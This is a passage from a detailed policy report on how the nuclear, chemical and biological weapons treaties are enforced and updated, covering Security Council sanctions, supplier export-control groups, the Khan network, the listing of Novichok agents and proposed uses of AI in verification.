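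Russia then became the first state to use Article VI when it asked the Security Council in October 2022 to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The proposal fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the veto did not decide the outcome, though accounts of the BWC often blame it for the failure of Article VI.

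The veto better explains why governments did not file complaints in earlier cases, such as the American decision not to take the Sverdlovsk outbreak to the Security Council. A government has little to gain from using Article VI against a permanent member, even with a strong case. Permanent members can still use the article for publicity when their own case is weak.

### From evidence to penalty

The dates below run from the first strong public evidence to the first penalty that an international body imposed or, in Iran's later case, that a UN procedure restored.

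| Case | Evidence | Penalty | Who imposed it | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's hidden enrichment | August 2002 | December 2006 | Security Council | Enrichment grew until 2013; Iran then accepted limits |
| Iran's undeclared sites | 2019 | September 2025, formally for breaking the 2015 deal | Britain, France and Germany, through snapback | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
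| Syria's attacks after joining the CWC | April 2014 | April 2021 | OPCW conference | The declaration stayed incomplete until the government fell |
| Salisbury poisoning | March 2018 | None; governments acted within weeks | Individual governments | Navalny poisoned in 2020 |
| Chemicals in Ukraine | 2022 | None for chemical use | Individual governments, from 2024 | Reports of use continue |
| Cuban and Russian complaints under the BWC | Disputed | None | Nobody | No finding to act on |

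When international bodies imposed penalties, they took between four and seven years to do so. Governments acting alone were much faster because they needed no one else's agreement, but their measures bound only themselves. The clearest case of a state changing its conduct after a penalty is Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. National sanctions on its oil and banking hurt it more than the UN's sanctions did.

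### How much depends on five governments

Whether a state faces compulsory penalties depends almost entirely on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council has imposed heavy sanctions over these weapons on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, in years when none of the five was willing to protect them. Its response doesn't reliably match the seriousness of the offence. Iran received four rounds of sanctions without having built a weapon, while Syria received none for killing dozens of people with sarin after promising the Council to give it up.

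Iran's restored sanctions show that careful drafting can reduce this dependence only partly. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but only because they had agreed to the snapback mechanism in 2015, when relations were better. That mechanism expired in October 2025. Since the sanctions returned, the two countries have kept the sanctions committee idle, and the United States accuses Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft. Abolishing the veto might therefore achieve less than its critics hope, because sanctions that two large economies refuse to apply are weak whatever their legal status.

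The OPCW can partly avoid this problem because its members can investigate and suspend by majority vote. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, calls its investigations into who was to blame in Syria "illegitimate" and an encroachment on the Security Council's powers, according to TASS's *Russia warns of attempts to encroach on UN Security Council powers*. The CWC's text does not mention a permanent team for assigning blame, and the parties created one by a vote, without amending the treaty. But the team's findings punish nobody by themselves, and the treaty expressly allows the conference to suspend a member's rights. Russia's objection is also weaker because it vetoed the Council's own investigators a few months before that vote.

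### Findings without punishment

Some defenders of the treaties think this emphasis on penalties overlooks much of the value of investigations. An impartial finding gives cautious governments a reason to join sanctions and makes denial less credible. An investigation also preserves evidence, which can matter years later. OPCW staff are still working to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria since 2013, now with a Syrian government that wants to hold the perpetrators to account.

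Findings can also clear a state that has been falsely accused, as the IAEA's nuclear findings on Iraq did in March 2003, although they did not prevent the war. Ukraine had no comparable body to turn to in 2022. Trusted inspectors could have visited the laboratories that Russia named and reported what they contained, but diplomats could only record that they disagreed.

Syria is the strongest evidence against relying on official findings to deter violations. In 2016 the joint UN and OPCW team blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks. No penalty followed, and the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun came the next spring. A government that has seen others go unpunished may conclude that it can be exposed without serious consequences. Sudan has been accused of using chemical weapons in its civil war and promised to investigate itself. Britain said in November 2025 that it expected results soon, and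 a year later it was still asking Sudan to finish.

Inspection findings seem to help most when an independent team can reach the site early and enough governments are still open to persuasion. The nuclear and chemical treaties can sometimes meet those conditions, even when penalties are slow. The BWC has no inspection team, so even a Security Council without vetoes would usually have to decide which government to believe.

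## How do export controls support the treaties?

Export controls are meant to work when a company wants to sell something abroad, whereas inspectors and the Security Council usually deal with a violation after the violator has its equipment. An NPT party may not supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The BWC and the CWC forbid parties to help anyone acquire the weapons. But none of the treaties lists the pumps, valves and fermenters that a weapons programme might buy, so two groups of exporting countries wrote their own lists.

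### Two groups of exporters

Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree on which exports required safeguards under the NPT, according to a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the talks, which produced the "Trigger List", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Neither India nor France, a major exporter, belonged to the NPT. The main suppliers, including France, therefore started a separate forum in London in 1975, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

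The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published guidelines in 1978 and then did not meet regularly until 1991. By its own account, its members resumed meeting because Iraq, an NPT state with a secret weapons programme, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed ones. In 1992 the NSG added a second list, for dual-use goods.

Iraq also prompted the chemical controls. In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments responded with export controls, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the rules, and 15 countries attended it in Brussels in June 1985 (this account is from the Australia Group's *History*). The resulting Australia Group extended its controls to biological weapons in the early 1990s.

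| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 48 governments, including Russia and China | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus; a list change can also pass if nobody objects by a deadline |
| Lists | Trigger List and Dual-Use List | Chemical precursors; chemical equipment; biological equipment; human and animal pathogens and toxins; plant pathogens |
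| When a member refuses a licence | It notifies the others of dual-use refusals, and they consult it before approving the same sale | The others consult it before approving an essentially identical sale |
| Legal force | None, until members write the rules into national law | None, until members write the rules into national law |

The export control groups decide by consensus, so any member can veto new rules. Since 2022 the war in Ukraine has made agreement harder in the groups that include Russia. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how governments looked to the Australia Group to show that such cooperation still works. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) still agreed changes to its lists after its plenary meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to a speech by an Argentine ambassador (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

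### From a list to a licence

Suppose a German company wants to sell a 100-litre fermenter to a dairy in Kenya that develops yoghurt cultures. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters of 20 litres or more. The EU has copied the entry into its own list, which binds German companies, so the seller must apply to the German licensing office.

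The office then has to judge whether the sale makes sense. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list factors to consider, including the buyer's record, the plausibility of the stated use, the role of any middlemen, and how well the importing country controls its own exports. Officials would also check whether another member had refused the dairy the same kind of fermenter. They would probably find nothing worrying and approve the sale, perhaps on condition that the dairy ask before reselling the machine. If they refused, any other member state would have to consult Germany before letting one of its own companies fill the order. Without that rule, strict governments would lose business to lax ones and have a reason to loosen their own controls.

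Germany alone decides. Neither group votes on licences, and a government that approves a reckless sale faces complaints from its partners but no penalty from the group.

Control lists can't include everything a weapons laboratory needs, because it also uses glassware, computers and ordinary pumps, and no government could license every sale of those. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Australia Group therefore both have a "catch-all" rule, which the NSG adopted in 2004. Under the Australia Group's version, officials who suspect a buyer can tell the exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, and an exporter who knows of a weapons purpose must notify the authorities. Ordinary pumps would need no licence if the customer were a dairy, but could need one if the customer worked for a weapons programme.

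Catch-all rules depend heavily on intelligence, because officials have to know something about the buyer before they can intervene. They are also harder to coordinate. The Australia Group's consultation rule does not apply to catch-all refusals, although members are encouraged to tell each other about them.

### Full-scope safeguards and the exception for India

The NPT requires safeguards on the nuclear material involved in an export, but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear program. A supplier could therefore sell a safeguarded reactor to a state that was making plutonium for bombs in another reactor. The NSG closed this gap in 1992. Its members now sell Trigger List items to a non-nuclear state only if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, also called "full-scope" safeguards. The rule gave states outside the NPT a commercial reason to join, and it shut out India, Pakistan and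 Israel.

The United States then asked for an exception for India, which it wanted as a strategic partner. In September 2008 the NSG agreed to let members sell India Trigger List goods for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, even though its military plants would stay outside safeguards. India had promised to separate its civil and military facilities, accept an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and align its export rules with the NSG's (the group's text is *India NSG Exemption*, 2008). Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* records that some members were reluctant. Any one of them could have blocked the decision, and they got a commitment that members would report the transfers to India they approved.

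Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection. India agreed to safeguards on 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building. Critics answered that imported fuel for those reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. That is possible, but there is no clear sign of it in the size of the arsenals. Independent estimates put India's stock at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, and Pakistan's stock grew at roughly the same rate without an exemption.

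The damage to the rule itself is easier to see, because India got most of the trade that the NPT offers to members who give up nuclear weapons, even though it had refused the treaty and tested weapons. Pakistan has asked for similar treatment, and China has sold it more reactors, claiming that an agreement made before China joined the NSG in 2004 covers them. India applied to join the NSG in 2016, but China has blocked it. India has been a member of the Australia Group since 2018, which was less awkward because it belongs to both the BWC and the CWC.

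### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to build its enrichment plant, buying many of the parts from European companies. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates also sold the technology to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya.

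The network spanned several countries, including some NSG members. A trader in Dubai handled orders, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, and European engineers and businessmen supplied tools and advice. In October 2003 a tip from American and British intelligence led officials to divert a ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy, where they found thousands of centrifuge components on their way from Dubai to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its knowledge, but many outsiders doubt this.

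The NSG's rules could do little about a factory in Malaysia or a port in Dubai, because neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group or had a comprehensive export control law. Members had also enforced their own controls weakly, even though European governments had known for years that Khan was buying in Europe. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

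Access to a supplier did not guarantee a bomb, however. Libya spent several years and a great deal of money on the network's goods, but it lacked the engineers to use them. When inspectors arrived, it had only a few centrifuges set up and had enriched no uranium.

### A rule for every state

The Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to "develop, review and maintain appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls". The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the treaties. States must also criminalise attempts by private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must account for and guard related materials. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour.

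The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective". A committee collects national reports and matches states with donors who can help them draft laws, but it has no inspectors and does not punish anyone. Some governments objected that 15 countries had in effect legislated for all the others without negotiating a treaty.

Even so, the resolution led many governments to pass new laws. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Brockmann reports a significant increase in national control systems, most of which use some version of the Australia Group's lists, often by way of the EU's. Hardly any of these countries joined the group itself. Since 2007 only Mexico and India have joined, while Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have formally promised to follow its rules as non-members. The number of new laws doesn't show how well countries enforce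 them, though, and a country can copy a control list without having anyone who can recognise the items on it.

### Are the suppliers a cartel?

Many developing countries see the groups as clubs of rich states that decide in private what everyone else may buy. Each treaty gives them some legal basis for this complaint. The NPT promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC make comparable promises for biology and chemistry. During the CWC negotiations, non-aligned states argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to the chemical trade. States still disagree over the same issue in the BWC talks in Geneva.

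China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the Australia Group's 42 member countries voted for any of them, but Kazakhstan, which had promised to follow the group's rules, voted for all three. Brockmann thinks the resolutions drew support from wider grievances, including sanctions and particular licence refusals. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all buyers, from sanctions, which aim to change one state's behaviour. That distinction has become less convincing as the United States and China use export controls against each other.

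The suppliers reply that they fix no prices or quotas and that refusals are rare. The NSG adds that most of its members are major importers who must give the same assurances as anyone else, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. It can also cite the final document of the 2010 NPT review conference, in which all the parties encouraged each other to use guidelines like its own. Companies are also more willing to sell sensitive machines to countries that prevent their resale.

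This reply is fairly persuasive for chemicals and biology. The Australia Group's *Activities* lists licensing requirements for 89 chemical precursors, a tiny part of the chemical trade, and members are supposed to refuse exports only where they have a well-founded concern. But outsiders can't verify the low refusal rate, because governments keep refusals confidential. The rate also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal or a long delay.

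The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has more trouble defending its controls. Its guidelines call for particular caution with enrichment and reprocessing technology, so a state with a clean record may still be unable to buy it. The suppliers can say that Article IV of the NPT never mentions enrichment, and that a plant that can make bomb material is a special risk whoever owns it. That is a good reason to refuse, but they are still denying technology to states with clean records, and the exemption for India makes this look worse. Brazil and South Africa take part in the NSG despite their complaints about the NPT's inequality, which suggests that some critics find the rules more useful as members.

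### Do the controls slow anyone down?

The best evidence that export controls work is indirect, because a government that abandons a weapons programme for lack of parts rarely says so.

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states that had received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that had not. This suggests that withholding such help matters. But the states that obtained help may also have been the most determined to get the weapons, and might have been more likely to succeed even without it.

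Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), found that successful nuclear weapons programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about 17. The slowdown coincides with the spread of export controls, but Hymans mainly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists and drove out good managers. Too few programmes have succeeded since 1970 to separate the two explanations, and both could be right.

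The most pessimistic study is R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), which examined centrifuge development in 20 countries. Kemp argues that many developing countries could build early centrifuges without much foreign help, so supply controls will stop fewer and fewer countries. Libya's failure with purchased machines partly fits this argument because it suggests that skilled engineers matter more than parts. It also suggests that a country without such engineers can't quickly make up for the lack by buying machines.

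Export controls on chemical weapons have also had mixed results. West German and other companies helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s, even though the Australia Group already existed, and the scandal led its members to tighten their rules. Iraq responded to the controls on precursors by trying to make more of them itself, which cost it time and money but did not stop its programme. There are too few confirmed biological weapons programmes to compare.

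Export controls therefore seem to delay weapons programmes rather than prevent them, and to delay weak industrial states more than strong ones. They also help expose these programmes, a benefit that these studies don't capture well. A buyer who has to use middlemen leaves behind invoices, shipping records and dissatisfied partners. The seizure of the *BBC China* and UNSCOM's discovery of Iraq's growth medium both depended on information of that kind.

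### Goods that never cross a border post

Technology such as a reactor design can be emailed abroad without customs officers knowing. The NPT's export rule does not cover such technology, as Tropepi told the 2026 review conference, but the NSG's guidelines do. Both NSG lists include software and technical information related to the goods on them.

The Australia Group counts sending technical data by email, fax or telephone as an export. It also controls "technical assistance", which can mean training, consulting or spoken advice. An engineer who explains to a foreign client how to run a listed freeze-dryer may therefore need a licence even if no equipment leaves the country. Governments can't monitor every conversation, so they rely on companies and universities to recognise when they need a licence, and on audits and prosecutions afterwards.

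The Australia Group's rules leave a great deal uncontrolled because they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, meaning anything available without restrictions on passing it on. A licensing system could hardly work without these exemptions, since it would have to cover every biology journal. But the public-domain exemption means that the rules control a machine's design only until somebody legally publishes it.

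The control lists change over time. For example, the Australia Group's entry on DNA synthesis equipment once covered machines that could make continuous strands longer than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 units of genetic code) with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the threshold was 0.5 kilobases, with no error-rate requirement, so the entry now covers many more machines. In 2021 the group added software that designs genetic sequences for these machines. Members discussed the change in May and adopted it by the no-objection procedure, and the US Commerce Department made it a US rule that October (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021)). Under that rule, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination (the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation*).

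The software entry applies only to programs designed for the listed machines, and the group exempts software that is generally available to the public. A biological design program that anyone can download would normally not be covered.

The Australia Group's biological equipment list of October 2025 has no entry for AI models as such. The statement from the group's June 2026 plenary reports updates to the lists, but on AI it says only that members discussed it and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). Tropepi's account of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's work since 2022 does not mention AI. American controls on advanced AI chips are a separate national measure.

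The existing rules on technical assistance might cover some uses of AI. If a company's chatbot gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for making a listed item, that could resemble consulting for which a human engineer would need a licence. But the licensing system is designed for exporters who know their customers and have time to apply before each transfer. A chatbot may answer millions of strangers a day, and much of what it tells them comes from public sources that the rules exempt.

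## How do the treaties keep up with new science?

Members of the export control groups can revise their lists at an annual meeting, but amending one of the treaties is much harder. A single vote against an amendment to the CWC defeats it, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT. Governments have therefore looked for ways to keep the treaties current without amending them.

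Broad wording such as the general-purpose criterion takes the least effort, because nobody has to update it. Lists are narrower, but factory managers can use them to see what to report and inspectors can use them to see what to look for, and some lists have a quicker procedure for changes. Governments can also give inspectors new powers, as with the Additional Protocol, but each government then has to accept those powers for itself.

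### How Novichok got onto the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and one of them began describing the programme publicly in the early 1990s. None of the agents was on the CWC's schedules when the treaty entered into force in 1997. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011 but found only contradictory published claims that nobody could verify.

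The general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use these agents as weapons, but the rules for declaring and inspecting Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to them while they were off the schedules.

Article XV of the CWC has a shortcut for technical changes to the schedules. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. The parties then have another 90 days to object. If none do, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, so even an uncontroversial change can take about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties.

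Nobody used the shortcut for seven months after the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018. Guatemala asked in April whether it might apply, and Russia suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change, but only a party can formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one on 16 October. The Executive Council backed their proposal in January 2019, while Russia dissociated itself from the decision. By then Russia had submitted its own package of five additions. The Council rejected the package in February, largely because the OPCW's staff judged that one of the five did not qualify for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the November conference.

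Russia then modified its package. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, it changed its position on the Western proposal once other states accepted the Russian one. The conference adopted both together on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury attack and 600 days after the formal proposal.

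Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said this first update to the schedules demonstrated the treaty's "adaptability" (TribLive, *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*). About ten weeks after the update took effect, Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added.

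Kelle argues that the case shows the limits of using lists to put a general ban into practice, and wants the parties to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. The argument is persuasive, because chemists can vary a molecule faster than 193 governments can agree to list it. The update still had practical effects. Governments have to declare facilities that make the listed agents, and the OPCW has added data on some of those agents to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples.

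### Narrowing the law enforcement exception

The parties took much longer to respond to the gassing of hostages in the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, which raised the question of whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The OPCW's advisers explained in 2018 that these chemicals differ from tear gas, which mainly irritates the eyes and airways for a short time. They "can have a very low safety margin" when sprayed into the air, because the gas spreads unevenly and people respond differently to the same dose.

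On 1 December 2021 the conference adopted a decision on aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which Australia, Switzerland and the United States had initiated. The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US State Department count reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) does not amend the CWC, but it records the parties' view that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Other permitted uses of the chemicals are unaffected, and police may still use tear gas. According to LatestLY's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing aerosol nerve agents*, the State Department said that the vote effectively ended the law enforcement exemption, which is true only for this group of chemicals.

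Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision does not specify which chemicals it covers, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000, including some used in farming and medicine. But the decision concerns spraying by police, so it does not affect those uses. A list would also have left out new chemicals, as the treaty's own lists once left out the Novichok agents.

A more serious difficulty is whether the decision binds the ten states that voted against it. In a 2014 whaling case, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support could not count as an agreement among all the parties on what their treaty meant. Russia, whose use of these chemicals in 2002 first drew attention to them, could make the same argument.

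### The OPCW's advisers and AI

The Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who do not represent their governments. It advises the Director-General but cannot change any rules. A workshop in 2017 discussed uses of AI, and the board's 2018 report on new science had a section on the subject. In 2025 a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries spent a year studying AI.

The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations. The experts found that AI tools already help chemists plan how to make a compound and predict its properties, and that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic one. They were particularly interested in automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. These are still mostly in advanced research centres, but they need less hands-on skill, so they "could alter traditional indicators" of weapons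 work. For example, an intelligence service that watches for the recruitment of experienced chemists might have less to notice.

Several recommendations concern companies that the OPCW has no authority over and can only try to persuade. The experts want OPCW staff to keep a list of firms that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that do not check who their users are. The staff would also work with governments on a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries.

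Other recommendations are about the OPCW's own work. Software would digitise and translate declarations, extract the figures and flag inconsistencies, and a human expert would approve each record. This could help with the many discrepancies in trade data. The experts also propose an AI assistant, cut off from outside networks, for staff and inspectors, and AI models to help identify chemicals from instrument readings. They also suggest using AI to look for threats that the schedules miss. The results could warn governments early but would be dangerous if they leaked.

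None of this would give inspectors access to more places. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) explains that the group kept to science and left political questions to the Director-General and the parties. The experts also want the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, but it is already short of money. Britain has called for substantial reform of verification at the CWC's next review conference, in 2028 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero).

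Campaigners think this is too slow. Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, told the OPCW's 2025 conference that AI-related risks were advancing faster than oversight could adapt, and asked for international norms on using AI in the chemical industry. They cited a list of conferences and research projects, which shows that the OPCW is paying attention to AI but is weak evidence of how fast the risk is growing.

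The OPCW is also still building its capacity to test for toxins such as the epibatidine in the Navalny case. In October 2026 it was only considering a draft decision to create a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The Executive Council has since backed a decision to strengthen this kind of analysis.

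### Biology without a science board

The BWC has no schedules of banned agents that could go out of date. Article I covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the parties have clarified its scope in declarations at their review conferences. In 1986 they confirmed that it applies to developments in genetic engineering and biotechnology, and that it covers artificially created agents and synthetic copies of natural toxins. In 1996 they added molecular biology and applications of genome research. The treaty would therefore cover a microbe designed with AI software without new wording.

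These understandings carry more weight than the OPCW's 2021 vote because all the parties present agreed to them. But requiring everyone's agreement also lets a single government block a new understanding. The 2022 conference could not agree on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty, so the latest full set of understandings dates from 2016.

The BWC also lacks a permanent body to tell governments what has changed in biology between review conferences, which are normally five years apart. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, held a trial meeting in Trieste to show how one might work. There, 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI and stressed the need for continuous review. The Working Group in Geneva has been trying to design a permanent version since the 2022 conference asked for one.

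The proposed mechanism would have a body open to any party and a smaller reporting committee to do the detailed technical work, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August 2026 agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. They also thought that a scientific body could deal with disagreement by recording dissenting views in its report.

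CBW Events (2026) reports that delegates working on the text that month agreed to let the mechanism set up working groups for a fixed period. The paragraph on choosing its officers still had two disputed passages, one of them related to consensus. On the last day, according to CBW Events (2026), delegates settled the make-up of the reporting committee, including how to replace a member who leaves. The parties could choose a replacement at an informal meeting, avoiding the cost of a formal one.

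Governments would have a larger role in the biological mechanism than in the OPCW's board, so the mechanism would be less independent. That larger role may be necessary for agreement, and a body that includes sceptical governments might persuade them more easily. But if every conclusion needed consensus, a government could keep an unwelcome finding out of the report. None of the agreed text takes effect unless the Working Group finishes its work in December and the 2027 review conference accepts the result.

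Researchers are testing tools that might one day help inspectors. One project in Hamburg, featured at the UNIDIR events, uses AI to monitor industrial fermentation. The software learns the normal readings for a bacterial strain and raises an alarm if new readings suggest that somebody has substituted another strain. This could protect trade secrets better than having an inspector take samples, but the work is at an early stage and would need the plant's cooperation.

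### New reactors and old accounting rules

Nuclear safeguards track the material, so a new way of enriching uranium does not require a new rule. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to declare its uranium whether it enriches it with centrifuges, magnets or lasers. Finding an undeclared plant is harder, and critics of laser enrichment fear that it could make such plants smaller.

South Korean scientists secretly used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The government disclosed the experiments to the IAEA in August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol entered into force, probably because the protocol requires wider declarations. Laser enrichment is now closer to commercial use. An American company, Global Laser Enrichment, applied in 2025 for a licence to build a plant in Kentucky. US regulators had earlier rejected a request from the American Physical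 Society to make applicants for enrichment licences assess the proliferation risk.

The Additional Protocol also has lists of activities and equipment that states must report. The IAEA's board can amend these lists on expert advice, and changes take effect four months later, much faster than under the CWC.

New reactors create a different problem for inspectors, who count large, numbered fuel assemblies at most existing reactors. A pebble-bed reactor uses balls of fuel about the size of a billiard ball. Each of the two at China's Shidao Bay plant is designed to hold about 420,000 balls, which move through the core continuously, so inspectors can't check a serial number on every one. The risk is limited because each fresh ball contains only about 7 g of uranium enriched to roughly 8.5%, or 0.6 g of uranium-235. A significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, would take about 126,000 balls.

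Some molten-salt reactors dissolve the fuel in a hot liquid that circulates through the plant. There are no separate pieces of fuel to count, so the operator has to estimate how much material is in the pipes and tanks, with the same kind of measurement error that occurs at reprocessing plants. A design that also processes its fuel on site would be the hardest to safeguard.

Many new reactor designs also need uranium enriched well beyond today's usual fuel, but still below the 20% line above which the IAEA considers it directly usable in weapons. In *Science* in 2024, R. Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued that this line is too high and suggested stricter treatment of uranium enriched above 10% to 12%. The IAEA has not moved the line. Lowering it would require more frequent inspections while the agency's budget is frozen, and would upset companies that have designed reactors around the present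 limit.

AI companies have added to the pressure for new reactors. In October 2024, Google agreed to buy electricity from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build, and Amazon invested in X-energy. Both companies' reactor designs use pebble fuel enriched well above 5%. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical study for the AI Now Institute, describes companies hoping for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. One large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The study counts only five small modular reactors in operation and 62 in design.

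Guerra and Khlaaf fear that the rush will weaken regulators. They also criticise plans to use language models to draft licensing documents, because the models would need sensitive nuclear data, which could then leak. The concern about data is reasonable, but their figures suggest that few of these reactors will run before the 2030s, so the IAEA has more time than the companies' plans imply. Many of the first will be in the United States, where the IAEA inspects only what the government offers. The IAEA will face a harder test when companies sell the reactors to countries without nuclear weapons.

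To prepare for that, the IAEA encourages designers to plan for cameras, seals and measuring points from the start, which it calls "safeguards by design". This is cheaper than altering a finished plant, but it depends on companies taking the advice.

The IAEA's own trials of AI have concentrated on reducing routine work. It has explored software that learns to recognise objects such as spent fuel casks in surveillance pictures, so that inspectors can skip the uneventful ones. If each of its nearly 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 74 million pictures a year. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have about 74,000 false alarms to check, or roughly 200 a day.

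False alarms are therefore acceptable here, since each takes a few seconds to check and leads to no accusation. A missed removal would be much worse, and the software would have few real diversions to learn from. Inspectors could partly guard against misses by checking a random sample of the pictures the software discards.

### Why the checks fall behind

The starting points in this table are a matter of judgement, so the delays are only rough guides.

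| Development | Early sign | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | Salisbury attack, March 2018 | On Schedule 1 from June 2020 | 27 months, or nine years from the advisers' first look |
| Spraying of chemicals that act on the nervous system | Moscow siege, October 2002 | Conference decision, December 2021 | 19 years |
| AI in chemistry | OPCW workshop, 2017 | Expert report, March 2026, with no new rule | Almost nine years |
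| New biology | Review conference asks for a science mechanism, December 2022 | Draft text only | Nearly four years so far |
| Laser enrichment | Secret South Korean experiments, 2000 | Disclosure to the IAEA, 2004 | Four years |
| Uranium fuel enriched to 10–20% | Kemp and colleagues' critique, 2024 | None | Still open |

It is usually harder to update the ability to check for banned weapons than the definition of what is banned. The wording of the CWC and the BWC covered Novichok agents, epibatidine and engineered microbes before any diplomat discussed them. Checking for them takes laboratories, reference data, trained staff and access to the right building. Governments have to pay for all of this and agree to the access.

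The longest delay in the table, however, came from an undefined term. The CWC's negotiators didn't define "law enforcement", and the parties took 19 years to rule out one use of chemicals for that purpose. The danger had been obvious since the hostages died in 2002, so scientific uncertainty can't explain much of the delay. Governments disagreed about what their own police should be allowed to do, and broad wording is better at covering new substances than at settling disputes about their purposes.

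New powers for inspectors spread even more slowly. Dozens of states still do not have the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors such powers, in force almost thirty years after the IAEA's board approved it.

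## Did the treaties change what states do?

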